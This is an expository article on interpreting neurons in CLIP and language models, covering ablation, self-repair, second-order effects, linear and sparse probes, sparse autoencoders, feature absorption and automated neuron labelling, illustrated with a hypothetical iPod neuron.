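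Suppose that another neuron has an activation of 10 for any small white object, such as a bar of soap, a charger or an iPod. If one in 500 of these objects is an iPod, a high activation is very poor evidence of one. Suppose also that the neuron's weight is 0.3 for "iPod" and 0 for the other captions, so it adds 3 points to the "iPod" score. In the example from the beginning, the scores were 26 for "iPod", 24 for "remote control" and 20 for "apple", and "iPod" had a probability of 88 percent. Without the neuron, the "iPod" score falls to 23 and CLIP's top caption becomes "remote control", with a probability of 72 percent. CLIP therefore recognises this iPod only because of the neuron's contribution, even though the neuron is a poor iPod detector.

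### Lowering and raising an activation

Researchers can tell such cases apart by changing a neuron's activation, but not the weights, and observing the output. In an ablation, they hold the activation at a fixed value, usually zero or the neuron's average.

The effect of removing a neuron depends on the value that replaces its activation. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that, in networks that classify small pictures, setting units to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their average activation. They point out that setting a unit to a value it rarely takes could severely disrupt the network. For example, a neuron that has an activation of 10 on one image in ten and 0 on the rest has an average of 1, which it never takes. For an iPod neuron that is almost always at zero, the two methods would give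 nearly the same result because its average is also close to zero.

The opposite intervention is to raise an activation, which Goh and colleagues did while studying how CLIP matches images with words for emotions. They first used the approximation above to estimate which neurons contribute most to captions such as "I feel jealous". Because the approximation is inexact, they then tested the top neuron for each emotion by running the image encoder on a blank image and raising that neuron's activation. The score of the matching emotion word went up in every case they illustrate.

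A blank image contains no faces or words that could also raise the score, so this is good evidence that the neuron can push CLIP towards the word. It is weaker evidence that CLIP depends on the neuron for real photographs, where many other neurons are active too. Goh and colleagues don't report how much the scores rose, or whether the scores of unrelated words rose too.

The same analysis shows that a neuron's name can be a poor guide to its use. For example, the neuron for the years 2000 to 2012 contributes to "I feel embarrassed". The researchers suggest that the text encoder associates the period with embarrassment. This use would be hard to guess from the neuron's top images. An iPod neuron could similarly help CLIP match pictures with captions about jogging or nostalgia.

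The effect of raising an activation also depends on the rest of the image. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a network that generates pictures of buildings. Activating 20 units associated with doors added a door only in plausible places, such as where there had been a window, and not in the sky or on a tree. A test on a blank image therefore wouldn't show what raising the iPod neuron's activation does to CLIP's output for a street scene.

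### The debate over selective units

Before CLIP, researchers disagreed about whether neurons that respond mainly to one class matter more to a network than other neurons. Morcos and colleagues measured how selective a unit is with

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that excites it most and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. An iPod neuron that averages 8 on iPods and 0.5 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.88.

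Morcos and colleagues ablated units one at a time and compared each unit's selectivity with how much its removal hurt performance. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.095. In one of the networks that classify small pictures, it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of that negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. They concluded that studying highly selective units may be misleading and that such units might even harm performance. But they had measured selectivity only for classes, and left open whether the result extends to features such as snow or wheels.

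Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that ablating a unit can greatly reduce accuracy on a few classes while barely changing overall accuracy. They ablated a unit that responds to beds in a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and by 15 points for bedrooms. Each class has the same number of test images, so a 23-point loss in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. By the same arithmetic, a network that lost all ability to recognise iPods would lose at most 0.1 points of overall accuracy on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

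Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity poorly predicts how much overall accuracy falls when the unit is removed. But they found that removing more selective units caused larger losses in the worst-affected class. The worst of 365 classes will show some loss by chance, so a drop of a few points would mean little. However, for more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points, while removing randomly chosen sets of units had a negligible effect on individual classes.

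Bau and colleagues looked at groups of units in a similar network, VGG-16. They ranked the 512 units of its last convolutional layer by how much each one's removal harmed the recognition of a class. To avoid choosing units that mattered only by chance, they ranked them on training images and measured the effect of removing groups on other images. For ski resorts, the test was to distinguish them from all other scenes, with guessing right 50 percent of the time:

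| Units removed | Accuracy for ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing only the four most important units reduced ski resort accuracy to 64.0 percent, more than halfway to chance. These units detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. The network evidently uses them to recognise ski resorts, although none of them is a ski resort neuron. CLIP could similarly recognise iPods through neurons for screens, wheels and white plastic, even if another neuron detected iPods perfectly.

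The two sides' results are compatible because removing a unit can severely damage accuracy on a few classes while barely changing average accuracy across classes, and each side measured a different one of these effects. For CLIP, a claim that the network uses a neuron therefore has to specify the captions it is choosing between. The neuron for small white objects in the example matters when the choice is between an iPod and a remote control, but it might not when the choice is between an iPod and a horse.

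### Why removing one neuron can change little

A network may use a neuron even if ablating it has no visible effect. Suppose that "iPod" leads "remote control" by 5 points and that three neurons each contribute 2 points to the lead. Removing any one of them leaves a lead of 3 points, so the answer is still "iPod". Removing all three puts "remote control" ahead by a point. Someone who removed them one at a time and looked only at the answers would wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

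*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports this kind of redundancy, with some features present in several units, and links it to the robustness of the network studied. Certain training methods encourage redundancy. Dropout, for example, switches off randomly chosen units during training, and a network could compensate by copying information from one unit to several others. Morcos and colleagues found that networks trained with dropout lost little accuracy until the share of ablated units exceeded the share switched off in training.

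In the example, measuring scores instead of answers would reveal each neuron's 2 points. But scores can also mislead if the network has self-repair, in which later parts of the network compensate for the removal. Suppose a backup neuron in a later layer receives 6 from neurons that detect the device's outline and −6 from the iPod neuron, so its activation is normally 0. Ablating the iPod neuron removes the −6, so the backup's activation rises to 6 and the backup supplies the missing points. The score for "iPod" barely changes, even though those points came from the iPod neuron before the ablation.

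Redundant neurons are already active before the ablation, but a backup neuron becomes active because of it. Thomas McGrath and colleagues described self-repair in language models in 2023, and CLIP researchers have since looked for ways to measure a neuron's contribution without triggering self-repair.

### Direct, indirect and second-order effects

Yossi Gandelsman, Alexei Efros and Jacob Steinhardt developed such a method for CLIP's Vision Transformers in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*. In these models, every position in the image has a running list of numbers, and each layer adds its results to it. At the end, a linear step P turns the list at the class token into the image's embedding. A neuron with activation pᵢ at position i adds pᵢw to the list there, where w is the neuron's fixed set of output weights.

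This gives three ways of defining the neuron's effect on the embedding:

- The direct effect is what the neuron adds at the class token itself, after the final linear step: P p₀w.
- The indirect effect is the total change in the embedding when we replace the neuron's activations with their averages and let all later layers recalculate.
- The second-order effect is what later attention heads carry from the neuron to the class token, and from there straight to the output.

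In CLIP, the direct effects of these neurons are nearly the same for every image, so they do little to distinguish an iPod from anything else. The indirect effect covers every route to the output, but it includes self-repair. The second-order effect of a neuron on an image x is

φ(x) = Σₕ Σᵢ pᵢ(x) · aₕᵢ(x) · P Wₕ w

The sum runs over all attention heads h in later layers and all positions i. The number aₕᵢ is how much attention the class token directs to position i in that head, and the matrix Wₕ describes how the head transforms what it carries. Only pᵢ and aₕᵢ depend on the image. The last part, P Wₕ w, is a fixed direction in the space that images and captions share. (The formula leaves out normalisation steps, which the researchers include in their experiments.)

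In an invented example, the iPod neuron has an activation of 4 at the patch showing the device and 0 elsewhere. One head directs 0.5 of its attention to this patch, and its fixed direction adds 3 points to the score for "iPod" per unit of attention-weighted activation. Another head directs 0.1 of its attention there, and its direction subtracts 2 points per unit. The neuron's contribution is 4 × 0.5 × 3 − 4 × 0.1 × 2, or 5.2 points. If both heads attended only to other patches, the contribution would be 0, however strongly the neuron fired.

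To measure how much the effects matter, the researchers replaced the effects of all neurons in a layer at once with their averages. They then tested the zero-shot ImageNet accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-B-32, a 12-layer model. Accuracy was 52.3 percent when they averaged out the indirect effects of layer 9, and 29.6 percent when they averaged out only the second-order effects.

Removing one route does more damage than removing all of them. To remove only the second-order route, the researchers subtract its contribution from the finished embedding, so later layers cannot compensate. They attribute the difference to self-repair, which is probably a large part of it. But the indirect effect also includes routes through later neurons, which might have partly cancelled the second-order effect even in the intact network. The 29.6 percent figure measures how much of CLIP's answer depends on this route,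 not how well CLIP would work with those neurons disabled.

Each neuron has a significant second-order effect on less than 2 percent of the images. When the researchers kept each neuron's effect only on the images where it was largest and replaced it with an average value elsewhere, accuracy hardly changed. Effects this sparse could still span many concepts, since 2 percent of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images is 1,000, as many as there are in 20 classes. A neuron that CLIP used only for iPods would affect about 0.1 percent of the images, the share in the iPod class.

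### Describing an effect in words

A neuron's second-order effect points in roughly the same direction for every image on which it is large. The researchers replaced each effect with a multiple of one fixed direction r, plus a constant, and accuracy fell only negligibly. Because captions have directions in the same space, they could then approximate r as a weighted sum of a few text embeddings:

r ≈ Σⱼ γⱼ g(tⱼ)

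The texts tⱼ came from the 30,000 most common English words, or from about 28,000 image descriptions written by ChatGPT. With 128 texts per neuron, the approximations nearly preserved CLIP's original accuracy. The neuron pushes the embedding towards the text tⱼ if the weight γⱼ is positive, and away from it if γⱼ is negative.

This kind of label describes what the neuron does to the output, whereas a label based on top-activating images describes what the neuron responds to. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* reports that the neurons it labels this way have a systematic causal effect on the model's captions.

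Neuron 2914 in layer 9 is the source of the ships and cars example. Its leading words are "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and the images on which it has the largest effect include both cars and boats. The leading image descriptions mention a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and the neck folds of a Bullmastiff. The researchers treat the neuron as polysemantic. Luxury could be the common topic of the yachts, limousines and pinstripes, but it is harder to connect to the dog. Either way, the neuron pushes the embedding towards ships when it responds to a car, so it can't be relied on to distinguish the two.

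### Misleading CLIP through shared neurons

If CLIP uses such neurons, an object that shares neurons with the wrong answer should sometimes mislead it. The researchers tested this by making pictures of one object, such as a ship, that CLIP would classify as another, such as a truck. They selected the 100 neurons in layers 8 to 10 whose directions best matched the difference between the two classes, then took the 25 words with the most weight in those neurons' descriptions. A language model combined these words with "ship" in short image descriptions, under instructions to avoid anything related to trucks. An image generator then produced 100 pictures, and the researchers removed any that showed a truck or lacked a ship.

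They compared the results with three other ways of choosing the words: from random neurons, from the neurons' indirect effects, and by picking words whose own embeddings matched the difference between the classes. The table gives the average number of images per 100 that misled CLIP over three runs:

| Object and wrong answer | Random neurons | Indirect effects | Similar words | Second-order effects |
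|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse as automobile | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| Dog as deer | 0.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 22.7 |
| Bird as frog | 0.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Ship as truck | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Ship as automobile | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 7.0 |

Second-order effects gave the highest rate in every row. The advantage is clearest for dogs and for ships mistaken for trucks. For birds, it could be due to chance, because the rates varied by several points from run to run. Words from random neurons almost never misled CLIP, which supports the idea that overlaps inside neurons influence its answers.

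Still, apart from the dogs, at least 92 of every 100 pictures failed to mislead CLIP, even though the researchers chose words from 100 neurons at once. A shared neuron usually isn't enough to change the answer when other neurons still respond to the ship. Like the dollar signs, the added objects affect many other neurons, so the experiment doesn't isolate any one neuron. If the iPod neuron also pushed CLIP towards "parking meter", we could expect a few odd mistakes on pictures of iPods, but not a general confusion between the two.

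### Neurons and the heads that carry their signal

The imagined iPod neuron is in a ResNet, where the calculation is different. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, studied RN50x16, a larger version of CLIP's ResNet. After the last convolutional layer, a single attention layer with 48 heads combines the positions of the image into the embedding:

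f(x) = Σₙ Σₕ Σᵢ aₕᵢ(x) · zᵢₙ(x) · Wₙₕ

Here zᵢₙ is the activation of neuron n at position i, aₕᵢ is head h's attention to that position, and Wₙₕ is a fixed direction for each neuron-head pair. Because the embedding is a sum, we can calculate an iPod neuron's contribution without ablating it. If we do ablate it, there are no later neurons to compensate, although the heads' attention could shift and other neurons in the same layer could be redundant with it.

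The formula gives each neuron 48 directions, one per head, and they don't all point the same way. Bu and Gandelsman replaced the contribution of every neuron–head pair with a multiple of that pair's direction, and ImageNet accuracy stayed at 70.7 percent. With only one direction per neuron, accuracy fell to 66.9 percent, and with four it was still only 70.0 percent. A single description of a neuron's effect on the output is therefore incomplete.

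Their main example is neuron 624, which responds to butterflies. Its contribution through head 21 is largest for images of clothing with butterflies on it. The researchers found such sub-concepts for all six neurons they examined closely. They had ChatGPT compare top images, then checked some of the suggested pairs themselves. They chose the six at random from thirty neurons whose directions closely matched an English word, so the result may not hold for neurons without such a close match.

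It is also unclear what information the pair passes to the rest of CLIP. Its direction is far closer to the caption "butterfly" than to "butterfly clothing", and its description in words includes no clothing. Perhaps this head mostly signals "butterfly" when the butterfly is on a shirt. Bu and Gandelsman add that the pairs remain polysemantic, with unrelated pictures among their top images.

Most pairs contribute little. Averaging out the weakest 80 percent reduced accuracy by only about 5 percent, and the remaining 20 percent include about ten pairs per neuron on average. An iPod neuron might affect the score for "iPod" through one of these pairs and the score for "headphones" through another. CLIP could then use the neuron mainly to recognise the device in one photograph and the headphones in another, depending on which head attended to it, even if the neuron's activation was 10 in both.

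## Whether combinations of neurons make better detectors

CLIP's output depends on many neurons at once. The completeness claim, that CLIP has not detected an iPod when the iPod neuron is inactive, can therefore be true only if the other neurons don't together carry the same information.

### Concepts without a neuron

San Francisco is the best-known counterexample. CLIP often recognises the city, although researchers at OpenAI found no neuron for it. In their own photographs, CLIP sometimes recognised the neighbourhood too, such as Twin Peaks. The researchers looked at what contributed to the answer, and it didn't seem to break down into obvious parts like "California" and "city". They suspect the information lies in a direction, meaning a pattern of activations across many neurons, or in some more complex structure.

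This is an anecdote without numbers, and people searching thousands of neurons can miss one. Public figures provide broader evidence, since Goh and colleagues report that the vast majority of people CLIP recognises have no neuron of their own. CLIP represents them through combinations of neurons, which are often related to the person. For example, the Trump neuron responds more weakly to Mike Pence, and this response helps CLIP represent Pence. The researchers found no neuron for Jennifer Aniston, but one for the television series "Friends" fires for her.

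A concept's neuron can also fail to fire when the concept is present. CLIP's general neuron for the United States mostly doesn't fire for the names of American cities. More specific neurons, such as one for the West Coast, fire instead. The Europe neuron does fire for the names of European cities, though. Someone who assumed that an image contains nothing American whenever the United States neuron is inactive would be wrong about a picture of the words "Los Angeles", and the neuron's top images wouldn't reveal the problem. An iPod neuron could have the same gap if CLIP had a separate neuron for the iPod Shuffle.

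### Adding up neurons with a linear probe

A linear probe tests whether a combination of neurons carries information about a concept. It gives each neuron a weight, adds up the weighted activations and turns the sum into a probability:

p(iPod | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), where z = w₁a₁(x) + w₂a₂(x) + … + wₙaₙ(x) + b

Here aᵢ(x) is the activation of neuron i, wᵢ is its weight and b is a constant. A researcher collects and labels images with and without iPods, then uses a program to find the weights and constant that best fit the labels, leaving the network unchanged.

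In the following invented example, neuron A responds to iPods and parking meters, and neuron B to iPods and bars of soap. Both weights are 1 and b is −7.

| In the image | Neuron A | Neuron B | z | Probability of an iPod |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPod | 5 | 5 | 3 | 95% |
| Parking meter | 6 | 0 | −1 | 27% |
| Bar of soap | 0 | 6 | −1 | 27% |
| Horse | 0 | 0 | −7 | 0.1% |
| Parking meter and soap | 6 | 6 | 5 | 99% |

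Neither neuron alone can detect iPods. Any threshold on A that accepts the iPod also accepts the parking meter, which excites A more, and soap causes the same problem for B. The sum separates the iPod from both the parking meter and the soap because only the iPod excites both neurons. It fails on the last image, where two unrelated objects together produce a higher sum than an iPod does.

A probe's probabilities depend on the base rate, as a single neuron's precision does. If a probe's probabilities were accurate on a training set in which half of the images showed iPods, activations that indicated a 95 percent chance of an iPod there would indicate only a 0.2 percent chance in a collection where one image in 10,000 shows one.

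In CLIP's ResNets, zero-shot classification works much like a linear probe, because each caption's score is roughly a weighted sum of activations. So the caption "a photo of an iPod" can get a high score from neurons for Apple, headphones and small gadgets even if the iPod neuron contributes nothing.

### Three neurons per class

To see how CLIP's neurons combine, Goh and colleagues trained a linear classifier for the 1,000 ImageNet classes and forced most of its weights to zero. The classifier used only three neurons per class on average. The last convolutional layer of RN50x4, a CLIP model, has about 2,560 neurons, so a full classifier on that layer would have about 2.56 million weights, and one this sparse would have about 3,000 nonzero weights.

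The classifier's top five answers included the right class for 56.4 percent of the images, compared with 0.5 percent for random guessing. The researchers call the result poor by modern standards but find it surprising that so few weights can do this much. In the tests of typographic attacks, CLIP met the stricter criterion of putting the right class first for 74.2 percent of the images without added words. Three neurons per class evidently carry a lot of the information, but a large part of it is elsewhere.

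Most neurons in this classifier count as evidence for several classes. The bird neurons support bald eagles, magpies, jays, storks and several other classes, and the string instrument neurons support the guitars, the violin, the cello and the banjo. A bird neuron can't distinguish a magpie from a jay by itself, so the classifier needs other neurons to tell them apart. For the iPod, which is also an ImageNet class, a hypothetical set of three neurons might be those for Apple, headphones and handheld gadgets.

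The experiment doesn't show how much the second and third neurons add, since Goh and colleagues report no accuracy for a classifier with one neuron per class. Choosing among 1,000 classes is also easier than detection, because every image belongs to one of the classes.

### One neuron against several in language models

The most thorough comparison of single neurons with small groups comes from language models. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained probes for more than 100 properties of text in seven Pythia models, which are openly available language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used k-sparse probes, which may give a non-zero weight to at most k neurons, and lowered k from 256 to 1. Finding the best group is difficult because a layer with 2,048 neurons contains about 1.4 billion groups of three. They therefore used a faster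 method, repeatedly training a probe and dropping the neurons with the smallest weights. For small k, they also used an algorithm that can find a provably optimal group.

For 21 compound words such as "social security", they looked for neurons that respond to the two words together but not to either word in other combinations. They found many single neurons that did this almost perfectly on the test data. On a much larger body of text, however, these neurons also fired for a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron responded to "prime factors", but 16 of its 20 strongest activations in 10 billion tokens came from German words beginning with "Schönhe".

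Three such neurons from the same layer all responded to "social security". Each also responded to other things, in some cases more strongly, but these differed from neuron to neuron. The sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens the researchers observed. The table of iPods, parking meters and soap shows the same mechanism.

This mechanism works especially well in text because only one pair of words can occupy a given position, so the unrelated phrases that activate the three neurons can't occur there together. A photograph, however, can contain both a parking meter and a bar of soap, so sums of a few ambiguous neurons may produce more false alarms in CLIP than in Pythia, particularly when a researcher pools activations over the whole image.

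For some properties, one neuron was almost enough. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that fire nearly only in French text, in the programming language Go, or in American patent documents. They set these neurons to zero to test whether the model used them. Removing one French neuron raised the prediction error on French text by 8 percent on average in the smallest model, but by only 0.2 percent in the largest, probably because many of the largest model's 524,000 or so neurons also carry information about French. A neuron can therefore detect French very well while its removal barely affects the model's predictions, which counts against the completeness claim even for the most selective neurons.

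When several neurons detect a concept much better than one, there are at least three possible reasons. The concept may be stored in superposition, as "social security" seems to be. It may be a union of narrower concepts. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that each responded to the athletes of one sport, which together could represent athletes in general. Or it may be an intersection, such as living female soccer players, with separate neurons for being alive, being female and playing soccer. A model could represent the iPod as a union, with neurons for the Classic, the Shuffle and the Touch, or as an intersection, with neurons for Apple and for music players. Checking which neurons fire together can distinguish a union from superposition, since usually only one neuron of a union fires for each example. It can't distinguish an intersection from superposition, because the neurons of an intersection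 all fire together.

### What a successful probe leaves open

A successful probe shows that a layer contains information about iPods, but not that the network uses it. The neuron in the earlier example detects iPods perfectly but adds the same amount to every caption's score. A probe would give that neuron a large weight, although it has no influence on CLIP's choice. Gurnee and colleagues warn that probing offers limited insight into causes, which is why they also removed neurons.

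The completeness claim depends on what "registered" means. If it means that the information is present somewhere in the network, a probe that detects iPods while the iPod neuron is inactive refutes the claim. That probe isn't enough if "registered" means that the network acts on the information. CLIP's own answer can settle this second version. If CLIP correctly answers "iPod" for a photograph that leaves the iPod neuron inactive, other neurons produced the answer, at least when the list of captions includes close competitors.

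Probes also learn accidental cues from their training images. Suppose all the iPod images are product shots on a white background and the others are holiday photographs. A probe could do very well by detecting white backgrounds, but it would miss an iPod in somebody's hand and mistake a kettle on a white background for an iPod. Testing it on held-out images from the same two sources wouldn't reveal the problem.

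The choice of negative examples matters even without such an obvious cue. Gurnee and colleagues discuss a probe for politicians. If the negatives are random words, the probe may find a neuron for people in general, because few random words refer to people. If all the examples are names of people, the probe can't distinguish a neuron for politicians from one for political content. In one experiment, a neuron for the titles of scientific papers had an F1 score above 0.95 on their test data, where F1 is 2PR / (P + R) for precision P and recall R. Yet titles accounted for less than half of the neuron's activations. The rest came from section headings, which were rare among the negatives and so barely affected the score.

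A sparse probe can also leave out neurons that matter. If two iPod neurons carry the same information, the probe may select only one of them, so its selection may not include every iPod neuron.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe needs labelled examples of the concept, so it finds only what the researcher thinks of testing. A sparse autoencoder looks for many features at once without labels. It turns a layer's activations v into a list of feature activations φ, and then tries to rebuild v from them:

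φ = ReLU(Eᵀ(v − b))

v′ = Dᵀφ + b

E and D are learned matrices and b is a learned constant. Each row of D is the direction of one feature. In its simplest form, training minimises

‖v − v′‖² + λ Σᵢ φᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the reconstructed activations, and the second penalises feature activity. The weight λ sets the balance between them. Many newer versions replace the second term with a limit on how many features can be active.

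For the two neurons from the earlier table, suppose that an autoencoder has three features with directions of length 1: parking meter (1, 0), soap (0, 1) and iPod (0.71, 0.71). The photograph of the iPod gives the activations (5, 5). The autoencoder could rebuild them from the parking meter and soap features at strength 5 each, a total of 10, or from the iPod feature at strength 7.1. The penalty is lower for the iPod feature, which is correct. But the photograph with a parking meter and soap gives the activations (6, 6), and the penalty is again lower for the iPod feature, with a strength of 8.5 against a total of 12 for the two correct features. An autoencoder can therefore form a clean feature from ambiguous neurons and still confuse some of the inputs that those neurons confused.

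Its features also have no names, so people or programs usually name each one after the images that activate it most strongly. This again relies on inferring a label from top images.

### How focused the features are

The strongest claims for sparse autoencoders in CLIP come from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025). The researchers trained autoencoders on ImageNet, using activations at the class token of a large CLIP Vision Transformer. They had between one and 64 times as many features as the layer had entries, and about 20 features were active per image. To measure how focused each feature was, they compared all pairs of images in a large set:

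score = Σₙ≠ₘ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σₙ≠ₘ aₙaₘ

Here aₙ is the feature's activation for image n, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and sₙₘ is the similarity of images n and m according to DINOv2, a separate image network. A high score means that the images which activate the feature look alike. (The paper prints the number of pairs as the divisor, but rarely active features could then never reach the scores it reports.)

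The best original unit in each layer scored 0.01, while the best autoencoder features scored between 0.57 and 1.00. In the last layer, the original units averaged 0.0135 and the autoencoder features averaged between 0.12 and 0.23, depending on the autoencoder's design and size.

The researchers also asked people which of two sets of 16 top images looked more focused on one thing. Across 1,000 pairs of sets, people picked the higher-scoring set 56 percent of the time when the scores differed by less than 0.1, and more than 90 percent of the time when they differed by more than 0.5. The score therefore reflects how focused a feature's top images look to people. But an average feature scores only 0.1 to 0.2 more than an original unit, and for differences of that size people picked the higher-scoring set 66 percent of the time.

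The comparison is less fair to the original units than it looks. Most autoencoder features are at zero for most images, so their scores reflect only the few images that activate them. The original units are probably never at zero after rescaling. For example, a unit might have a rescaled activation of 1 for 50 photographs of iPods and 0.5 for 49,950 other images. Its top 50 images all show iPods, but pairs of iPod photographs make up only about four millionths of the total weight, so its score is close to the average similarity of two random images. That would explain why the original units' scores are nearly identical in every layer.

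These units are also entries in the final embedding or in the running list of numbers that each layer adds to. Gurnee and colleagues point out that there is no reason to expect a single entry in such a list to be meaningful, because no non-linearity acts on each entry separately. The Spider-Man neuron and the imagined iPod neuron come directly after a ReLU, where single units are more likely to be meaningful. The scores don't show how autoencoder features compare with neurons like these.

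Focus has a cost. The table shows what happened in the last layer when the researchers changed the number of features active per image:

| Active features per image | Average score | Variation in the activations that the features reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 31.3% |
| 10 | 0.19 | 60.6% |
| 20 | 0.16 | 66.8% |
| 50 | 0.07 | 74.9% |

With 20 active at a time, the features miss a third of the variation in the original activations. If some of CLIP's information about iPods is in that third, no feature will capture it.

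The features influence what a model outputs. The researchers inserted an autoencoder after the CLIP encoder in LLaVA, then gave LLaVA a white image and asked for a love poem. As they raised a feature associated with pencils, the poem began to describe pencils and eventually mentioned nothing else. In a larger test, they raised 1,000 features one at a time and asked LLaVA to describe the white image in one word. The average similarity between the word and the feature's top images rose from 0.212 to 0.259. (It was 0.283 for photographs paired with their correct class names and 0.185 for random pairs.) This is good evidence that the features can affect the output in the direction their top images suggest. But the researchers fixed the features at a chosen value throughout the image, so the tests provide little evidence about when a feature becomes active by itself.

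None of these measurements tests detection. A feature that responds only to front views of a white iPod Classic would get an excellent score but miss most iPods.

### Features that miss what their labels cover

Misses of this kind can result from the training method. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, tested whether autoencoder features in language models detect the first letter of a word, a property with a right answer for every example. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the model's activations and chose the autoencoder feature whose direction was closest to the probe's. They did this for every published autoencoder of one type for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Performance varied widely, and no autoencoder's features performed as well as the probes. Autoencoders with few active features tended to give high precision and low recall, while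 those with many tended to give the opposite.

One feature seemed to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score was 0.81, which a detector with no false alarms could get by finding 68 percent of the words. It did not activate on the word "short", although the model could spell the word and the probe recognised its first letter. A different feature, which responds to variants of "short", was active instead. When the researchers set that feature to zero, it had by far the largest effect on the model's answer for the first letter. The effect disappeared when they removed the part of the feature that pointed in the probe's direction before setting it to zero, so the feature for "short" was signalling the S in place of the first feature.

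Chanin and colleagues call this absorption and trace it to the penalty on activity. The word "short" starts with S, so a feature for the word and a feature for the letter could both be active on it. If their directions have length 1 and are at right angles, activating both at strength 1 adds 2 to the penalty. A single feature that points halfway between them can reproduce the same activations at strength 1.4, which adds only 1.4. Training therefore favours a "short" feature that includes the S direction, and an S feature that stays off for this word. In a small simulation, one feature was present in 25 percent of the examples and a narrower one in 5 percent, always together with the first. The autoencoder learned to leave the broader feature off when the narrower one was present, so the broader feature missed a fifth of its cases.

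The researchers found absorption in all of the hundreds of language model autoencoders they tested, and changing the autoencoders' size or number of active features didn't solve it. They did not test CLIP, but pictures have the same kind of hierarchy, since every iPod Shuffle is an iPod and every iPod is an Apple product. A limit on active features also favors using one feature instead of two. An "iPod" feature could therefore stay off for every Shuffle, and an "Apple products" feature for every iPod, while the top images of each feature still fit its label.

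Absorption differs from splitting, a simpler effect in which a concept divides into features that people can easily name. One autoencoder had a feature for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a small l, and a probe that used both was much better than a probe that used one. Someone who knows about both features can add them together, but with absorption they would have to find every narrower feature that fires in place of the broader one on some inputs.

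On this evidence, an ordinary linear probe is the better choice for detecting iPods if labelled images are available and don't contain misleading cues. An autoencoder is more useful for discovering concepts nobody thought to label.

### Features for images and features for captions

CLIP's images and captions share one space of embeddings, so one might expect an iPod feature in this space to respond to photographs of iPods and to captions about them. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, tested how far single dimensions of the space are shared. For each dimension d, they computed

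R(d) = average of |image value| / (|image value| + |caption value|)

over more than 10,000 image–caption pairs. They classed a dimension as image-dominant if R(d) was more than one standard deviation above the average, as text-dominant if it was more than one below, and as shared otherwise. They then deleted each group, or an equal number of random dimensions, and trained a classifier on what was left. For a large OpenCLIP model with 1,024 dimensions, the accuracies in percent were:

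| Deleted group | Dimensions | Images | Images, random deletion | Captions | Captions, random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 77.6 | – | 71.3 | – |
| Image-dominant | 426 | 75.0 | 75.7 | 70.2 | 69.4 |
| Text-dominant | 554 | 76.0 | 75.6 | 68.3 | 69.3 |
| Shared | 44 | 76.9 | 77.3 | 71.2 | 71.0 |

Deleting the image-dominant dimensions hurts image classification slightly more than deleting random ones, and deleting the text-dominant dimensions has the corresponding effect on captions. These differences are a point or less, so they are weak evidence for specialised dimensions. The redundancy is more striking, since the classifier lost only about 2 points on images with more than half of the dimensions deleted. We could therefore infer almost nothing about what the embedding contains from one silent dimension.

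The size of the shared group is uncertain. The paper calls shared features the majority but counts only 44 of 1,024. That count is also hard to reconcile with the definition of shared features as those within one standard deviation of the average. Nearly all of the other 980 values would have to sit in two tight clusters just beyond that distance, but Yan and colleagues describe a spectrum.

Learned features seem to divide more sharply between images and text. *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025) reports that most of the concepts it extracted from four models were active almost only for one or the other. The division was even clearer among the concepts that contributed most. The researchers conclude that images and captions match through indirect interactions between these one-sided concepts. An autoencoder trained on the shared space might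 therefore learn separate iPod features for images and captions, and the caption feature would not activate for any photograph of an iPod.

In both studies, "text" means captions that enter the text encoder. A note stuck on an apple is part of the image, so a feature that responds only to images could still fire for the word "iPod" handwritten on the note.

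## How to check a neuron's label

Networks have too many neurons for people to label them all by looking at pictures, so programs choose many of the labels. Each program tends to make certain mistakes, and a good test checks for those first.

### How a program chooses a label

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, introduced the method that Dalal and colleagues and Ke and colleagues later used. It needs a network, a collection of images without annotations, and a list of possible labels, such as the 20,000 most common English words. It has three steps:

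1. CLIP computes an embedding for every image and every label. The program multiplies them to get Pᵢⱼ = f(xᵢ) · g(tⱼ), a measure of how well image i matches label j.
2. The program runs the same images through the network under study and records the neuron's activation for each one, averaged over positions.
3. It compares this list of activations with the column of P for each label, and gives the neuron the label with the most similar column.

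Ordinary cosine similarity worked poorly in the third step. Oikarinen and Weng think it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron. Their preferred measure builds on weighted pointwise mutual information:

similarity(t) = log p(t | B) − λ log p(t)

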